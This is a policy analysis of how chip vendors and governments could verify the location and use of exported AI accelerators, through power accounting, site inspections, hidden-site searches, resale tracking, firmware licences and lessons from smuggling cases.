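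Monitoring equipment also has to be placed at the boundary between the transferred chips and the buyer's other machines. A tap at the edge of the site would miss traffic between the transferred chips and machines in the next row. A few taps may be enough if the transferred chips have their own network, but the checker may need to tap hundreds of links if the buyer has mixed the servers together. Power meters have the same problem when they serve both sets of machines. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies detection from a whole data centre's power draw, but that reading would include the buyer's other machines, so the vendor would need access beyond the chips it supplied.

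## Monitoring the rest of the site and finding undeclared sites

The vendor needs access to more than the 6,000 chips it supplied if it wants to meter the whole building's power or monitor a log-in server in the next room. It can ask for this access in steps, which generally become more expensive or more intrusive for the buyer. A buyer that would never let inspectors into all its halls might still agree to put the transferred chips in a separate hall.

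| Added access | What the checker can newly establish | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| A separate hall for the transferred chips | Whether they exchange data with other machines | Displacement |
| A declaration of every chip on site | The untransferred total, on the buyer's word | Chips left off the list |
| A site power account | Whether the declared chips roughly explain the electricity | Possibly thousands of chips |
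| Inspection of the other halls | Whether the declaration is true that day | What the chips compute |
| Verified shutdown of some machines | That those machines compute nothing | Work on machines that stay on |
| A declaration of all sites and rented capacity | The buyer's claimed total | Undeclared sites |
| A search for hidden sites | Whether a large undeclared site is likely | Small or well-hidden sites |

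Checking a separate hall is still item-scoped verification. Declaring, metering, inspecting or shutting down the site's other machines is facility-scoped, and any measure that concerns other sites is buyer-wide.

### A separate hall for the transferred chips

Suppose the 750 transferred servers are in the same rows as the buyer's other machines. The buyer moves them into one hall with its own door, network and power supply, and gives the inspector a list of every cable that leaves it. The inspector walks round the hall and compares the cables with the list. Network taps and limits on outgoing data would then go on the network cables.

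Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave the data centre. A camera at the hall door could do the same here. But someone can add a cable in minutes, so the inspector should also seal unused network ports and return unannounced.

All this makes a joint training run much harder to hide, but it does nothing about displacement, which needs no link between the two sets of chips.

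If the move puts each server out of use for two days, the buyer loses 288,000 chip-hours, or about 7% of a month's capacity. The vendor can avoid this loss by writing the separate hall into the contract before delivery. A separate power supply also lets the checker measure power use per chip. If the hall draws 6.3 MW while all 6,000 chips are busy, the hall uses 1.05 kW per chip, excluding cooling.

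### A declaration of every chip on site

The buyer can next list the maker, model, number and location of every accelerator it has on site. Vendors already ask for some information about a customer's whole business. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia can check that share only if it also knows the total services each partner offers.

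The listed chips that the vendor did not supply are much harder to check. For its own 6,000 chips, the vendor has serial numbers and public keys from the factory. It has neither for a Huawei accelerator, and Huawei has no duty to supply them to an American competitor. Even if a Huawei chip can sign a message, the vendor has no trusted registry to check the signature against. Older chips may lack the necessary security features, and the original invoice may be lost after a few changes of owner.

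A treaty could provide records that a vendor can't get. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, including Huawei, and from companies that build servers. National authorities would compare the records with what owners declare, and foreign inspectors would check samples. They argue that even secret government projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. They aim to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, so they assume much more political support than a chip sale is likely to have.

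Physical access can make up for some of the missing keys. Scher and Thiergart argue that it can often replace technical methods that aren't ready yet, and an inspector who opens a server can count its accelerators without needing a signature from each one. Baker and colleagues suggest checking what the chips are doing with external devices that both sides have examined, some of which could be added to chips with poor built-in security. Koopmanschap and Barten think such devices might work on any maker's chips, but it is an open question whether they cover every case.

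### A power account for the site

Chips that are running use electricity, whoever made them, so the checker can compare the site's consumption with the buyer's declaration:

unexplained power = site total − transferred chips − declared other chips − other load

Suppose the site draws 25 MW and each H100-equivalent uses about 1 kW, including its share of the server. The 6,000 transferred chips use 6 MW, the 10,000 declared H100-equivalents use 10 MW, and cooling, ordinary servers and offices use 4 MW. That leaves 5 MW unexplained, enough for about 5,000 more H100-equivalents. If the buyer has them, it has 15,000 H100-equivalents besides the transferred chips and could use them to reach 10^26 operations in 193 days instead of 289.

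The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions. If each H100-equivalent needs k kilowatts, the room for undeclared capacity is:

undeclared H100-equivalents = (25,000 − other load in kW) ÷ k − 16,000

| Power per H100-equivalent | Other load | Room for undeclared H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kW | 4 MW | 5,000 |
| 1.0 kW | 3 MW | 6,000 |
| 1.0 kW | 5 MW | 4,000 |
| 0.8 kW | 4 MW | 10,250 |
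| 1.2 kW | 4 MW | 1,500 |
| 0.8 kW | 3 MW | 11,500 |
| 1.2 kW | 5 MW | 700 |

An error of 1 MW in the cooling and other load changes the estimate of hidden chips by 1,000 H100-equivalents. A 20% error in power per chip changes it more, because that error applies to all 16,000 declared H100-equivalents as well as to any hidden ones. If each H100-equivalent draws 1.31 kW, the declared chips account for all the power. With both errors together, the checker can conclude only that the buyer has enough power for between 700 and 11,500 undeclared H100-equivalents.

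Errors of 20% are realistic. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 or H200 as 700 W and that of a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, as 1,000 W, but notes that the chips may draw less in practice. The B200 also does more work per watt, so a hall of B200s needs less power per H100-equivalent.

Published averages don't settle the matter either. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power requirement of the world's AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent. This may count only the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a whole AI data centre typically draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which would be 1.4 kW per H100. If all 16,000 declared H100-equivalents were H100s, they would account for 22.4 of the 25 MW at that rate, cooling included.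 The remaining 2.6 MW could power about 1,900 more.

The checker can replace some of these estimates with measurements by metering each hall and the cooling plant, and by running one server of each model at full load to see how much power it draws. The server test also limits how far a buyer can exaggerate its chips' power use. Otherwise, the buyer could claim that its older chips needed 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, which would raise their total to 15 MW and account for the unexplained 5 MW. Cooling needs vary with the weather, so a reading from a hot month is a poor guide to a cool one.

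The site total also has to be the power the buyer used, because the capacity it reserved may be much higher. In November 2025, Malaysia's government said that data centres there were using less than half of their declared electricity demand (Choy, 2025, *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity*). If the hypothetical buyer reserved 25 MW but the site draws only 20 MW, there is no unexplained power use. A utility bill can understate the total because it leaves out electricity that the buyer generates on site.

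Over 30 days, 5 MW comes to 3,600 megawatt-hours, or 3.6 million chip-hours at 1 kW per chip. The account of the transferred chips left only 227,000 chip-hours unexplained. The power account is therefore a poor way to catch small jobs, but an inspector can use it to detect that several thousand chips may be missing from the declaration. Meters on each hall may also show the inspector where to look.

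### Inspecting the other halls

An inspector who can enter every hall can check for undeclared servers far more reliably. If the buyer has 5,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, at eight per server, the building contains 625 undeclared servers alongside 2,000 declared ones. If the inspector picks 11 servers at random from the whole building and looks each one up in the declaration, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will not be listed.

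The inspector has to sample chips from the floor, because a sample drawn from the buyer's list would reveal missing chips but not chips the buyer left off the list. The inspector also needs a complete plan of the building, and should follow the main power cables and cooling pipes to see whether they lead to rooms the plan doesn't show. 5,000 H100-equivalents produce 5 MW of heat, and would be hard to run in a room with no way to remove it.

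The buyer may want to hide many things in these halls from a vendor, including competitors' products, customers' names and the layout of its network. It could cover labels and screens before the visit, supply the camera, and review the pictures before they leave the site. As with job logs, the inspector could report only whether the count matched the declaration. The count can still be reliable with these protections, as long as the inspector chooses which servers to check and the buyer can't declare a whole row off limits.

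Tenants are a further obstacle, because an operator that rents out floor space may have no right to open a customer's locked cage and may not know who uses the machines inside. A buyer can write inspection rights into new leases, but would have to renegotiate old ones. In the meantime, the inspector could at least meter the cages from outside.

Even with a perfect count, the checker would not know what the other 10,000 H100-equivalents compute. To find out, it would need logs, sensors and repeated jobs for them too, but it could rely less on the chips themselves and would probably meet more resistance from the buyer. This monitoring would be the real remedy for displacement on this site, but a buyer with secrets has the most reason to refuse the access it requires.

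### Switching off what nobody can check

Some old or unfamiliar chips may be impossible to monitor reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, propose that the owner switch these chips off and that someone continuously verify that they stay off.

Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 untransferred H100-equivalents are in this category. The buyer powers them down, and the inspector seals the racks and circuit breakers and leaves a meter on the power supply. The other 6,000 would need 482 days to perform 10^26 operations on their own, compared with 289 days for all 10,000. The buyer also can't use displacement to free chips that are switched off.

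Verifying that machines are off is much easier than verifying what they are doing. A server with eight busy H100s draws about 8 kW. A meter could easily miss that in a hall that uses 10 MW, where it is less than 0.1% of the total, but it is obvious in a hall that should be drawing almost nothing. The inspector still has to check for a second power supply and make sure that nobody has removed the chips, so seals and repeat counts remain necessary.

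Shutting down 4,000 H100-equivalents would lose about 35 million chip-hours a year, and few buyers would agree to that in order to buy 6,000 more. A shutdown seems more realistic for machines near the end of their lives, or for a few weeks during a dispute. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from their owners, including broken ones so that nobody repairs them in secret. A vendor might offer a discount on new chips in exchange for the certified destruction of old ones.

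### Declaring other sites

A buyer-wide declaration adds the buyer's other data centres and the capacity it rents. Rented capacity matters because, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes, most developers of the leading AI models don't own the chips they use. A complete list of the hypothetical buyer's property could still omit 20,000 chips that the buyer rents from a cloud provider.

The vendor can compare this declaration with company accounts, leases and electricity contracts. Published estimates of who owns the world's chips don't help much with a buyer this small. Epoch AI estimated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute it tracked at the end of 2025. It groups most smaller owners under "Other" and has no definitive breakdown of that category.

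Epoch AI's ownership figures cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which Epoch thinks account for the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. The figures exclude the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer. A buyer that mostly uses chips the figures don't cover could barely appear in the data.

### What governments ask data centres to report

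A government can require reports from every data centre in the country, whoever supplied the hardware. Malaysia is a useful test because its planned disclosure law would cover both power use and imports of graphics processing units (GPUs).

Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced the plan on 12 November 2026. He told reporters that companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then shipped them abroad, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口*. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning data centres would have to name the operators and locations.

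The minister later narrowed the plan. He said in a written reply that operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The bill on data centres isn't due in Parliament until 2027, so the details could change again.

If the law keeps this limit, officials will have a complete figure for the site's electricity use but an incomplete one for its chips. Suppose the hypothetical buyer's site is in Malaysia, and its 10,000 untransferred H100-equivalents consist of 4,000 older H100s and 6,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei. The buyer declares the 6,000 transferred chips and the 4,000 older H100s, but presumably doesn't have to declare the Huawei chips. Officials subtract 10 MW for the declared chips and 4 MW for other load from the site's 25 MW, which leaves 11 MW unexplained. The Huawei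 chips lawfully use 6 MW of this, but officials can't tell that apart from the other 5 MW, which may be powering 5,000 hidden H100-equivalents.

The plan is better suited to the minister's own concern, chips leaving the country. If a company declares 6,000 imported chips but its hall draws almost no power, officials have a reason to visit. But Tom's Hardware points out that operators may install chips long after importing them, and that reliable checks would require physical counts or a way to track individual chips. The minister hadn't said whether operators would have to provide models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect.

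Hidden chips are also harder to detect at larger sites. Malaysia had approved 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, and 55 of them were operating, according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. The approved centres average about 200 MW, eight times the hypothetical site. At that size, a 5% error in accounting for power is enough to hide 10,000 H100-equivalents.

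Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, and its data centres have not had to disclose their end users. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list. The trade ministry had already begun in July 2025 to require a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or ship them through Malaysia, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025).

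The ministry said in a statement on 13 November that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia, and that it visits data centres as part of its regular monitoring. Such visits could supply the physical counts that the reporting plan lacks. But operators often have confidentiality agreements with customers, so one analyst quoted by The Straits Times wants a secure and confidential reporting system set up first.

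Singapore passed a law in October 2026 for different reasons, mainly energy use and reliability. Data centres with a "critical IT load" of 3 MW or more will need a licence, as CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* explains. They will also have to meet standards for power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. A reliable figure would reduce the error that cooling adds to an account of the site's power use. Operators must also record key sustainability measures, according to The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline implementation*.

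At 1 kW per H100-equivalent, 3 MW is enough for about 3,000 H100-equivalents. A register that goes down to this size would help anyone looking for undeclared compute, though the operator of a hidden site would presumably not apply for a licence.

### Searching for hidden sites

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and asked how small a facility could become before each kind of check stopped working. They conclude that as facilities get smaller, finding hidden capacity fails first. Inspectors can monitor known chips one at a time at a site of any size, and can track new chips from a small number of factories. Smaller hidden sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to search.

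Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's ownership data. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. (These may be H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch uses to compare owners.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China and 3.36 million had other owners, some of them small companies and some unknown. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose for one buyer, since a million is more than 60 times the hypothetical site's whole capacity.

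Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch had located facilities housing 15% of the 20.2 million, or about 3 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the same percentage, but for the 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites, out of a total of roughly 15 million. The 15% may therefore be an old figure applied to a newer total. Epoch has continued to add to the database, which was updated on 23 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

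Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites. It learns of them from news, satellite images and its earlier research, then studies permits and company disclosures, according to its *Methodology*. This can work without the owner's help, but someone building a secret site would keep it out of most of those sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes it harder for others to repeat the search.

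Cooling equipment is the best clue to an undeclared site when viewed from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower on such a small building would be unusual.

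A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all those below. But the sample included only four data centres below 10 MW, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the test provides very little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW.

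Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for investigators to plausibly check. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and many other businesses also use steady power day and night. Even a 10 MW site can resemble a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters to check that none has become a secret data centre.

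Detection mostly works for sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owner isn't trying to hide them, and gets much worse below that size. If the owner is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be hard to hide. For example, a site can generate its own electricity to stay out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

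An ordinary search could therefore easily miss a second site where the hypothetical buyer has 5,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed earlier, such a site would need 579 days to perform 10^26 operations. A site with 9,000, still under the 10,000 mark, would need 322 days. Two sites of 5,000 could also share a job over a low-communication link, without either being large enough to stand out.

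This is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than look for secret buildings. If every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site, investigators only have to find the hidden stock once, because nobody can add to it. But a large hidden stock may already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would fill 20 sites with 5,000 chips each.

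People who work at a hidden site may reveal activity that satellites can't detect. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews, protected channels for whistleblowers and national intelligence work. Interviews and whistleblower channels need little new technology. They warn that the results depend on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. A small site has fewer technicians, suppliers and neighbours, so these methods also work less well on smaller sites.

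A vendor has almost none of a government's powers to search, but it only has to investigate one company. It can look through that company's filings, property leases, equipment loans and job advertisements, and may well find a site the buyer forgot to declare or thought nobody would notice. It would probably miss a site that another company owns on the buyer's behalf, so it could tell its own government only that it had found no second site, not that none exists.

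## When hardware is resold, repurposed or moved

Chips on the vendor's list can also end up at an undeclared site. Over several years, the hypothetical buyer will repair, move, sell or scrap some of its 6,000 transferred chips, and each time the vendor may lose track of them. A chip the vendor has lost track of is much like compute that was never transferred, because nobody can check whether its holder keeps to the conditions.

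Suppose that each year 4% of the chips still on the record drop off it. If r is the yearly rate and n the number of years:

chips lost from the record = 6,000 × (1 − (1 − r)^n)

The vendor loses track of 240 chips in the first year and about 1,100 after five years. Early in the fourth year the total passes 757 H100s, the limit under the US remote-access rule. At the 0.45% replacement rate that Avellar cites, failed chips would account for only about 130 of the 1,100, so most of the loss would have to come from sales, moves and poor record-keeping. To keep the total below 757 after five years, the vendor has to keep the loss under about 2.7% a year.

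Most of the missing chips are probably somewhere harmless, such as a university that bought a few second-hand servers, but they make theft harder to detect. An inspector who draws 59 chips at random from the original list after five years will fail to find about 11 of them. If someone has just stolen 300 more, that number rises to about 14, an increase that chance alone could easily produce. The vendor therefore has to trace missing chips every year, while people still remember what happened to them. If it accounts for nine out of ten missing chips each year, only about 120 will be unaccounted for after five years.

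### Events that should prompt a new check

| Event | What the checker loses sight of | Notice or consent | New check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | The new holder and its customers | Vendor's consent before the sale | Before shipping, and after the new holder installs the chips |
| End of a lease | The chips, between one customer and the next | Notice from the lessor | Count on return |
| Insolvency | Who controls the chips and who will buy them | Immediate notice, and consent to any sale | Count within days |
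| Takeover of the buyer | Who ultimately owns the chips | Notice before the deal closes | New ownership check |
| Repair or replacement | A chip outside its rack | Report within days | If failures are unusually common or a chip is overdue |
| Move to another hall | Network links and power meters | Notice before the move | Before the chips restart work |
| Move to another site | Location, and the machines nearby | Vendor's consent | Signed message from the new site |
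| Move to another country | The same, plus which country's laws apply | Vendor's consent and any export licence | Before shipping and after installation |
| New tenant | Who uses the chips | Notice before the first log-in | Again whenever the tenant's share grows substantially |
| Switch from serving models to training them | What the chips compute | Consent if the contract allows only serving, otherwise a new declaration | Re-run part of the first training job |
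| Scrapping | Whether the chips still exist | Notice listing the serial numbers | During destruction |

Resale is probably the hardest event to control, because the new holder never signed the vendor's contract. US export rules still apply to the chips, but the second-hand buyer may not know them. The original buyer's 750 servers could go to fifty companies, each needing its own ownership check. A respectable first owner also doesn't guarantee that later owners will be acceptable. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia.

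Leased chips are easier to track than sold ones because the lessor still owns them and can demand them back. Tracking is weakest while the chips are in a warehouse, where they have no power and can't respond to a location check. The lessor should count them when they arrive and again before they leave.

If the buyer becomes insolvent, the person running the insolvency has to raise money for the creditors and may welcome a high bid from an unknown trading company. A lender may also seize chips that secure a loan. The Blackwell rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai had been collateral for a loan. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the new US remote-access rule creates compliance problems for financial institutions as well as for suppliers and operators. The vendor would do best to get the lender's agreement to the conditions when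 the buyer takes out the loan, because courts in some countries can override a clause that takes effect only at insolvency.

Location checks don't detect a takeover, because the chips don't move. But if a Chinese group bought the hypothetical buyer, the buyer would become a restricted company under the US rules, and its own work on the chips could count towards the threshold. The notice clause should also cover the sale of a parent company, because the buyer may keep the same name after the sale.

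An unusually high number of reported chip failures is a useful warning. At Avellar's rate, the buyer should need to replace about 27 chips a year. If it reports 240, it may have a cooling problem, or it may be selling working chips and recording them as broken. To find out which, the vendor can ask for the failed chips back. A dead chip can't sign a message to prove its identity, so the vendor has to compare the markings on the processor with its factory records.

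The buyer can move all 6,000 chips to another site in ten batches of 600. If each batch has to respond from the new site before the next one leaves, no more than 600 chips are out of contact at once. Moving the chips between halls takes less time, but it can put them next to the buyer's other 10,000 H100-equivalents. A joint training run is easier to set up there, so the inspector has to check the cables again.

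The tenant or use of the hardware can change without anyone touching it. A tenant may start with 100 chips and add 50 a month, so the contract should require a running total of the tenant's chips, including those rented to related companies. Once the total is large enough, the US change-of-use rule may also require a licence. If the buyer switches from serving models to training them, the power readings should change, and an order for faster network equipment is another sign of the switch.

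### Making the obligation follow the chip

The vendor can register each chip to a responsible holder. When a chip is resold, the seller would stay registered as responsible for it until the new holder accepted the conditions, installed the chip and had it sign a message. If the chip disappeared on the way, the seller would have to explain what had happened, which would give it a reason to choose its customer and shipping company carefully.

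A consent clause lets the vendor examine the new holder before the sale. But the vendor also sells new chips, so it could refuse consent just to keep cheap used ones off the market. The contract should limit the grounds for refusal to the new holder's identity, location and intended use, and set a deadline for the vendor's answer.

A buy-back clause lets the vendor buy the chips back and resell them to someone it has already checked. This would be especially helpful in an insolvency, when the owner needs money quickly. An offer at the market price might not be enough, because smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China. The vendor therefore needs the right to buy at an agreed price, whatever anyone else bids. It would also need about $60 million to buy all 6,000 chips,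 even at a third of the price of new ones.

A buyer's obligations for a chip end when the chip is scrapped, so a dishonest buyer has a reason to fake its destruction. A recycling company's certificate is only as reliable as the company. A witness can provide better evidence by having each working chip sign a final message, checking the markings on the broken ones, and watching all of them being shredded. The registry then lists the chips' identities as destroyed. If one of those identities later appears in a response to a location check or in a warranty claim, the vendor knows that something went wrong.

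### Licences that run out

All these obligations depend on somebody keeping a promise. A renewable operating licence would give the holder a stronger reason to comply, because the chip would stop working without it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out an early version of this idea, which other researchers had proposed under the name "offline licensing". A licence is a small file in which a regulator allows one chip a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its work. The chip's firmware uses it like this:

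1. At start-up, the firmware looks for a licence with this chip's identity, a valid signature from the regulator, and a licence number higher than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, the chip refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the number permanently, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles while the chip works. When none are left, it stops the chip and looks for another licence.

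Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a chip like the H100, the licence would last about a week. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can email a list of chips to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

If the buyer sold its chips, the regulator would issue the next licences only after approving the new holder. If an inspection found chips missing, the regulator could stop renewing their licences. An owner could save up licences in advance, so Petrie suggests that before the regulator issues more, it ask for proof that the chip has used its old ones.

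Longer licences take up less of a chip's memory but let stolen chips run for longer. The chip has to record used licences in memory that nobody can reset, and Petrie thinks it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence uses one bit and 100 are free, each licence has to last at least 18 days to cover five years. With 20 free bits, each has to last three months. A weather service would probably prefer three months, because it would have time to contest a refusal before its forecasts stopped. But 300 stolen chips with three months left on their licences could do about 650,000 chip-hours, compared with 50,000 if they had a week left.

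The licence also depends on the chip's own security. Loading older firmware would remove the licence check, and Petrie is more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart that the H100 can prevent this. Someone with physical access might interfere with the cycle counter, and anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences freely. Petrie mainly replies that a physical attack may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. That seems reasonable if the attacker is a smuggling ring, but less so if it is a state.

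Without access to the chips' internal designs, Petrie estimated that developers could write a fairly robust firmware version in about six months, and that a more secure version built into new chips would take two to four years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) later endorsed a similar approach, in which a chip could also shut down or limit itself if it left its authorised area. The paper presents this as a supplement to export controls, one that should reduce the number of working smuggled chips.

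As of late 2026, neither Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act includes an operating licence, though Bill Foster's planned bill for 2027 would require a licence check. Buyers outside the US would have good reason to object, since a foreign regulator could then shut down their computers by not renewing the licence.

Several of these obligations are difficult or impossible to add once the vendor has sold the chips:

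| Obligation | New chips | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The vendor records each identity at the factory | Possible from old sales records, but the present holder may be unknown |
| Consent to resale, or buy-back | The vendor puts it in the contract | Only if the owner agrees |
| Licence in firmware | The vendor installs it and blocks older versions | Only if the chip has the right security features and the owner installs the update |
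| Licence built into the hardware | Possible after a redesign | Impossible |
| Proof of destruction | The vendor puts it in the contract | Only if the owner agrees, perhaps for payment |

The vendor's best chance of getting the firmware update onto chips it has already sold is to withhold something the owner wants. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade the hypothetical buyer if it wants another 6,000 chips, but it gives a smuggler no reason to install the update.

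### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is 110 times the hypothetical buyer's transferred chips, and about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI arrived at this figure by combining two calculations. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these numbers are fairly firm, such as the 1,776 H100s that a plea deal ties to Hao Global. Others are allegations that may be false, or concern chips that may never have reached China, so Epoch reduced the total. It then increased the total to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000.

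For the second calculation, Epoch estimated that 38 to 150 sellers operated in China's grey market in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Journalists can find such sellers because selling these chips isn't illegal inside China. After adding chips that bypass the sellers, Epoch got a total of about 700,000. Epoch gave the first calculation more weight in the final figure because indictments contain specific quantities.

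The most important assumption is the share of smuggled chips that appears in reported cases. Epoch's middle guess is about 25%, so it counts roughly four smuggled chips for every one reported. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), but chip smugglers may be much easier or harder to catch. To reflect this uncertainty, Epoch considers rates from 10% to 80%.

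Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Part of its evidence came from online listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch also took much of its grey-market model from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about the number of sellers or their sales, the later estimates share some of the error.

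Trade statistics are also consistent with large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China, but they do not prove it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $280,000 per eight-chip server, the price in one US case, the difference would pay for about 90,000 H100s. But two customs services often record the same trade differently, and not all servers contain AI chips.

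Publicly alleged cases of diversion alone involve about a quarter as much compute as China imported legally or made itself. Nvidia has described known diversion as "a drop in the ocean", which is hard to reconcile with these cases even if half of the allegations are wrong.

### What would have caught the reported cases

The US Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration (Hindustan Times, *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*). The same methods recur across cases. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases, and *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) also describes relabelled goods and stops in Southeast Asia.

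Prosecutors brought the **Janford Realtor** case in November 2025. Epoch attributes 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the case, equivalent to about 126 H100s. In April 2026, Epoch still described most of the allegations on its list as unproven in court. A basic customer check should have been enough, because a company with an estate agent's name should have to explain why it wants 400 AI accelerators. The order was probably too small to trigger a check that applies only to large customers.

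The three men charged in the Super Micro case in March 2026 allegedly conspired to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty. His case is still open, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

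Epoch counts roughly 80,000 chips in this case, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, half the total on its list. But it notes that the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. The rest of the count relies on broader statements, including that the company receiving the servers couldn't have stored or used so many. At 1 kW each, 80,000 chips need 80 MW, so a supplier that had asked to see an electricity contract before shipping might have discovered the problem years earlier.

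According to the indictment, Sun helped set up the dummy servers for the December 2025 inspection. The officer could also have caught the scheme then by asking for a signed message from a few of the servers. The equipment was supposedly in storage, but a deadline for installing it would have removed that excuse.

Prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that he allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going. No court has ruled on the charges. If they are true, a check for a signed first message from the stated data centre would have failed soon after the first delivery. One order was for 27 servers for a total of $7.6 million, or about 216 H100s if each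 server held eight. Checking that many chips remotely would cost almost nothing compared with the price of the order.

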